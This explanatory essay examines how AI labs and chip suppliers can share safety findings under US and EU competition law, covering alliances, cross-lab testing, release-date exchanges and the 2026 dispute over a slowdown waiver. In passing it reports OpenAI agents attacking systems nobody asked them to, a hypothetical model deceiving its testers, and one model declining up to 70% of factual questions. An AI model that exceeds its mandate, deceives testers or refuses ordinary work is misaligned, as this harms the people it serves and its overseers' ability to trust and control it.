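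Because the alliance works in public, its members don't need to trust each other with secrets, and they face little risk under competition law. Working in public also makes the alliance a poor place to report unfixed jailbreaks or unannounced capabilities.

In its founding statement, the alliance also asks governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, citing an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, closed AI tools blocked some of the analysis because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to analyze more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This is a good argument for letting defenders run capable models themselves, though it also suits Nvidia's commercial interests.

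The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, calls for four layers of oversight at developers of frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Mascellino reports no duty to share research, test results or incident reports with competitors or suppliers.

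Mascellino also mentions no deadlines. The December 31 date for forming safety teams and hiring auditors came later, from the White House in early December. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal obligations and, as Gan noted, doesn't limit how fast anyone works. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, dismissed it, saying "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

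None of the leading AI companies and chip suppliers belongs to all three schemes.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes |
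| Broadcom | No | Only its VMware business | No |
| AMD | No | No | No |

The accord is the only one of the three that brings Nvidia together with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies could use their regular meetings to agree on how labs and suppliers should report faults, but nothing in the published accounts suggests they have.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also exchanged safety findings directly. In the summer of 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's reasoning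 model o3 did about as well as Claude or better on many of the tests.

Each lab got an outside check on its models without revealing how it had trained them, because the testers only had to send prompts and read the answers. The labs also kept this work separate from a commercial dispute. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

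One weakness of the exercise is that the labs tested models that customers were already using, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US competition law. Testing before release could prevent harm, but it would also show a rival how capable the next model is and roughly when to expect it. Labs could reduce this problem by letting only a small team see the results, deleting the model's answers afterward and promising not to train on them. Using an independent evaluator would reduce it further.

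### When two labs tell one supplier their release plans

Competition law becomes relevant when information helps rivals predict each other's behavior. Suppose Lab A tells a chip supplier that it will release a model in March, and Lab B tells the same supplier that it will release one in April. The supplier has a good reason to know both dates, because each lab needs chips in time for its launch. But release dates are also competitively sensitive, and Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of what labs should be careful about sharing.

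What the supplier and the labs do next largely determines whether anyone has broken the law.

| What happens | US competition law | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier uses each date only to plan deliveries | Lawful | Lawful |
| A salesperson tells Lab B about Lab A's date, and Lab A had no reason to expect it | Probably no violation by the labs | Probably no violation by the labs |
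| Lab A expects the supplier to pass on its date, and Lab B delays its own release in response | Illegal if the evidence shows an understanding between the labs | Probably illegal |
| The supplier persuades each lab to delay on condition that the other does too | Very likely illegal | Illegal |

The last two rows describe a hub-and-spoke exchange, in which the supplier is the hub and its dealings with each lab are the spokes. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, a court also looks for a rim, an understanding among the labs.

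In the 1990s, for example, Toys "R" Us wanted toy makers to stop selling popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. The makers were reluctant to give up those sales unless their competitors did the same, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. A US appeals court upheld the FTC's case in 2000. The toy makers didn't need to meet to coordinate, because each knew that its own restraint depended on the others'.

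US courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two main standards. Some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. An exchange of information usually falls under this second standard, so a court would consider how recent and specific the information was and how many competitors the market has. Few companies compete in frontier AI, which makes any exchange of plans between them legally riskier.

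A company can face legal action under competition law for passing on information even if its customers never agree on anything in particular. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for basing its recommendations on private data from competing landlords. Under a November 2025 settlement, RealPage can train its software on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. Under a similar rule, a chip supplier would get little useful data, because it needs to know what labs will do over the next two years.

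EU law is stricter in some respects. It bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so companies can break it by knowingly cooperating instead of competing, even without a deal. In a 2009 case involving T-Mobile in the Netherlands, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting can be enough. The court also presumes that a company takes account of what it learns about a competitor's plans.

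The most relevant EU case for a shared supplier is VM Remonts (2016). A Latvian company hired a consultant to help it bid for a public contract, and the consultant used that bid to prepare bids for two competitors. The Court of Justice ruled that a company can be liable for an outside consultant's misconduct if it could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. By the same reasoning, a lab that shares its plans without conditions with a supplier that tends to pass on information might be taking a legal risk as well as a commercial one. A non-disclosure agreement would help show that the lab had not accepted that its plans would reach a rival.

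Google and Amazon complicate the example because they are both suppliers and competitors. When Anthropic tells Google its release date, a competitor learns it without a leak. Sharing the date can still be lawful if Google needs it to deliver the chips, but Google should then restrict it to the staff who plan deliveries, using a firewall like the one the FTC required of Broadcom.

Most safety findings don't raise competition-law problems, because they reveal nothing about a lab's commercial plans. Some messages mix safety findings with commercial plans, as when a lab says it is delaying a model from March to June because the model deceived its testers. The lab can usually separate the two by telling the supplier's delivery staff only that it needs the chips later, and telling safety researchers what the model did and how to test for it.

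### What trade secret and disclosure laws protect

In the second row of the table, Lab A has lost a secret, but the labs have probably not broken competition law. Lab A can try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract or under trade secret law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Such information can include a release plan, a training method or an alignment method.

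If a supplier misuses such a secret, a court can make it pay for the lab's losses and give up its own gains. If the supplier acted willfully and maliciously, the court can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages. In the earlier example, a supplier had a 10% chance of being caught and faced damages of $500 million, so misusing the secret paid off only if it expected to gain more than $50 million. The maximum additional award would raise that threshold to $150 million.

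Trade secret law does not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently, or from working it out by studying a product. A rival may lawfully read a new chip's specifications and guess why a lab wanted a certain feature. Independent discovery is a plausible defense in AI, where DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods within days of each other. Some non-disclosure agreements weaken the protection further with a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember.

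Secrecy rules can also hinder safety. If a lab reports a chip fault under a broad non-disclosure agreement, the supplier may hesitate to warn its other customers. The two companies can avoid this by agreeing in advance that the supplier may pass on fault reports without naming the lab that found them. US law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government to report a suspected violation of the law, but it gives no similar protection to an engineer who warns another lab.

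Laws that require AI companies to disclose safety information also make allowances for trade secrets. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

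SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The law therefore doesn't ensure that a chip supplier or a rival lab hears about an incident in time to act on it. It covers chip suppliers only if they train frontier models themselves.

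### Why an agreement to slow down is different

Competition law treats sharing a safety finding very differently from agreeing to slow down. Labs that agree to slow down give up some of their freedom to decide what to do about a finding, which sharing alone does not require.

The European Commission drew this line in a 2021 case about car emissions. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because the companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills. The agreement assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The Commission did not object to other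 parts of the cooperation, such as standardizing the tank opening and discussing the fluid's quality.

That case involved companies that agreed to be less ambitious about a public benefit, whereas AI labs would say they want to be more ambitious. Good intentions may not help them much in the US, though. A professional society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

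How labs arrange a slowdown also affects the legal risk. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs pause work on a model when tests show dangerous capabilities, and that other labs then pause work on similar models. Felstead analyzed how US law would apply to four ways of doing this.

| Arrangement | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because the labs have not agreed on anything |
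| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause under certain conditions | Considerable risk that a court would treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor to pause if its own or another lab's model fails | May count as a restriction on output, but the labs could argue for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | No violation |

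The third arrangement is the most relevant to chip suppliers, which could help confirm that labs had slowed down. If every lab promised the same supplier that it would slow down whenever the supplier reported that the others had, the supplier would be in much the same position as the mutual auditor. It would also be the hub in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. An independent auditor with objective tests would have a better legal argument than a supplier that profits from the labs' orders.

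### The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the industry to slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if companies spent the time on alignment.

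Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, he said that certain safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver.

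OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied two days later that the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The Trump administration was skeptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to companies asking for an exemption and new regulations at the same time, because new rules could make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. "Everyone should be deeply suspicious," he said (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a larger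 request than Amodei's narrow waiver.

Critics outside the government also questioned the labs' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A company can sincerely worry about safety and still benefit from an arrangement that makes it harder for others to catch up.

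On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops Grok. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged slowdown as a potential harm to paying subscribers. The consumers want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

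The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, without any internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to Stan, it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and other executives' responses as acceptance. It also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

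The public statements help the plaintiffs, who would usually struggle to find direct evidence of an agreement this early in a case. But executives can all say they favor slowing down without having agreed with each other to do it. US law also allows competitors to lobby together for a new rule, even one that would reduce competition. The case may depend on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did during the weeks of work Lehane mentioned. Their position is fairly strong if they exchanged safety findings, but much weaker if they discussed how fast each would develop new models. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement harmed them, for example by slowing improvements to the models they paid for.

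Many competition lawyers think that labs can cooperate on safety without an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not report how many experts answered, so its summary is only a rough guide to expert opinion. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise thinks that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, as he writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

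Felstead largely agrees about sharing. He expects most joint testing and exchanges of incident reports to survive a legal challenge, but thinks uncertainty and the cost of an investigation could still discourage them. So there is less disagreement about sharing safety findings than one might expect from the argument over a waiver. It is harder to decide whether labs should be allowed to agree on how fast they work.

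Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A slowdown required by law would avoid the antitrust problem, as in the last row of Felstead's analysis, and would give elected officials rather than the labs the final decision about the pace.

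### Proposals to protect safety cooperation

Felstead suggests several ways to reassure labs that want to cooperate. One is to build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects joint research. The act guarantees that courts will judge such research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project are also liable only for actual damages instead of triple that amount.

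Felstead thinks this law may already cover much joint safety research, such as designing tests together. Its wording is broad enough that a lab and a chip supplier could probably register some of their joint engineering too. The government publishes participants' names and general aims, so registration would give outsiders a record that most of these exchanges now lack. The law excludes exchanges of prices and other commercial information that the research doesn't reasonably require. It probably also excludes agreements to pause development, and Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

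Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress allowed it to lapse for about six weeks in late 2025, so companies can't assume such protection will last. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". The provision, as Felstead quotes it, is not limited to AI labs, so it could also protect a lab that warns its chip supplier. But a lab could also use the broad wording to justify sharing its release date, by arguing that the date relates to a risk. A safer version would list the types of information it covers, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does, and exclude prices and release plans.

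The government could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that cooperation was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. The leading AI labs would often fail both tests because there are so few of them, so Felstead recommends new guidelines with a safe harbor specifically for AI safety research.

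Finally, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. A group of labs and Nvidia could ask about an arrangement under which Nvidia sends every lab the same fault reports without naming the lab that found each fault. A favorable answer would mean that the department did not currently intend to sue, but private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers in *Buist*, could still sue.
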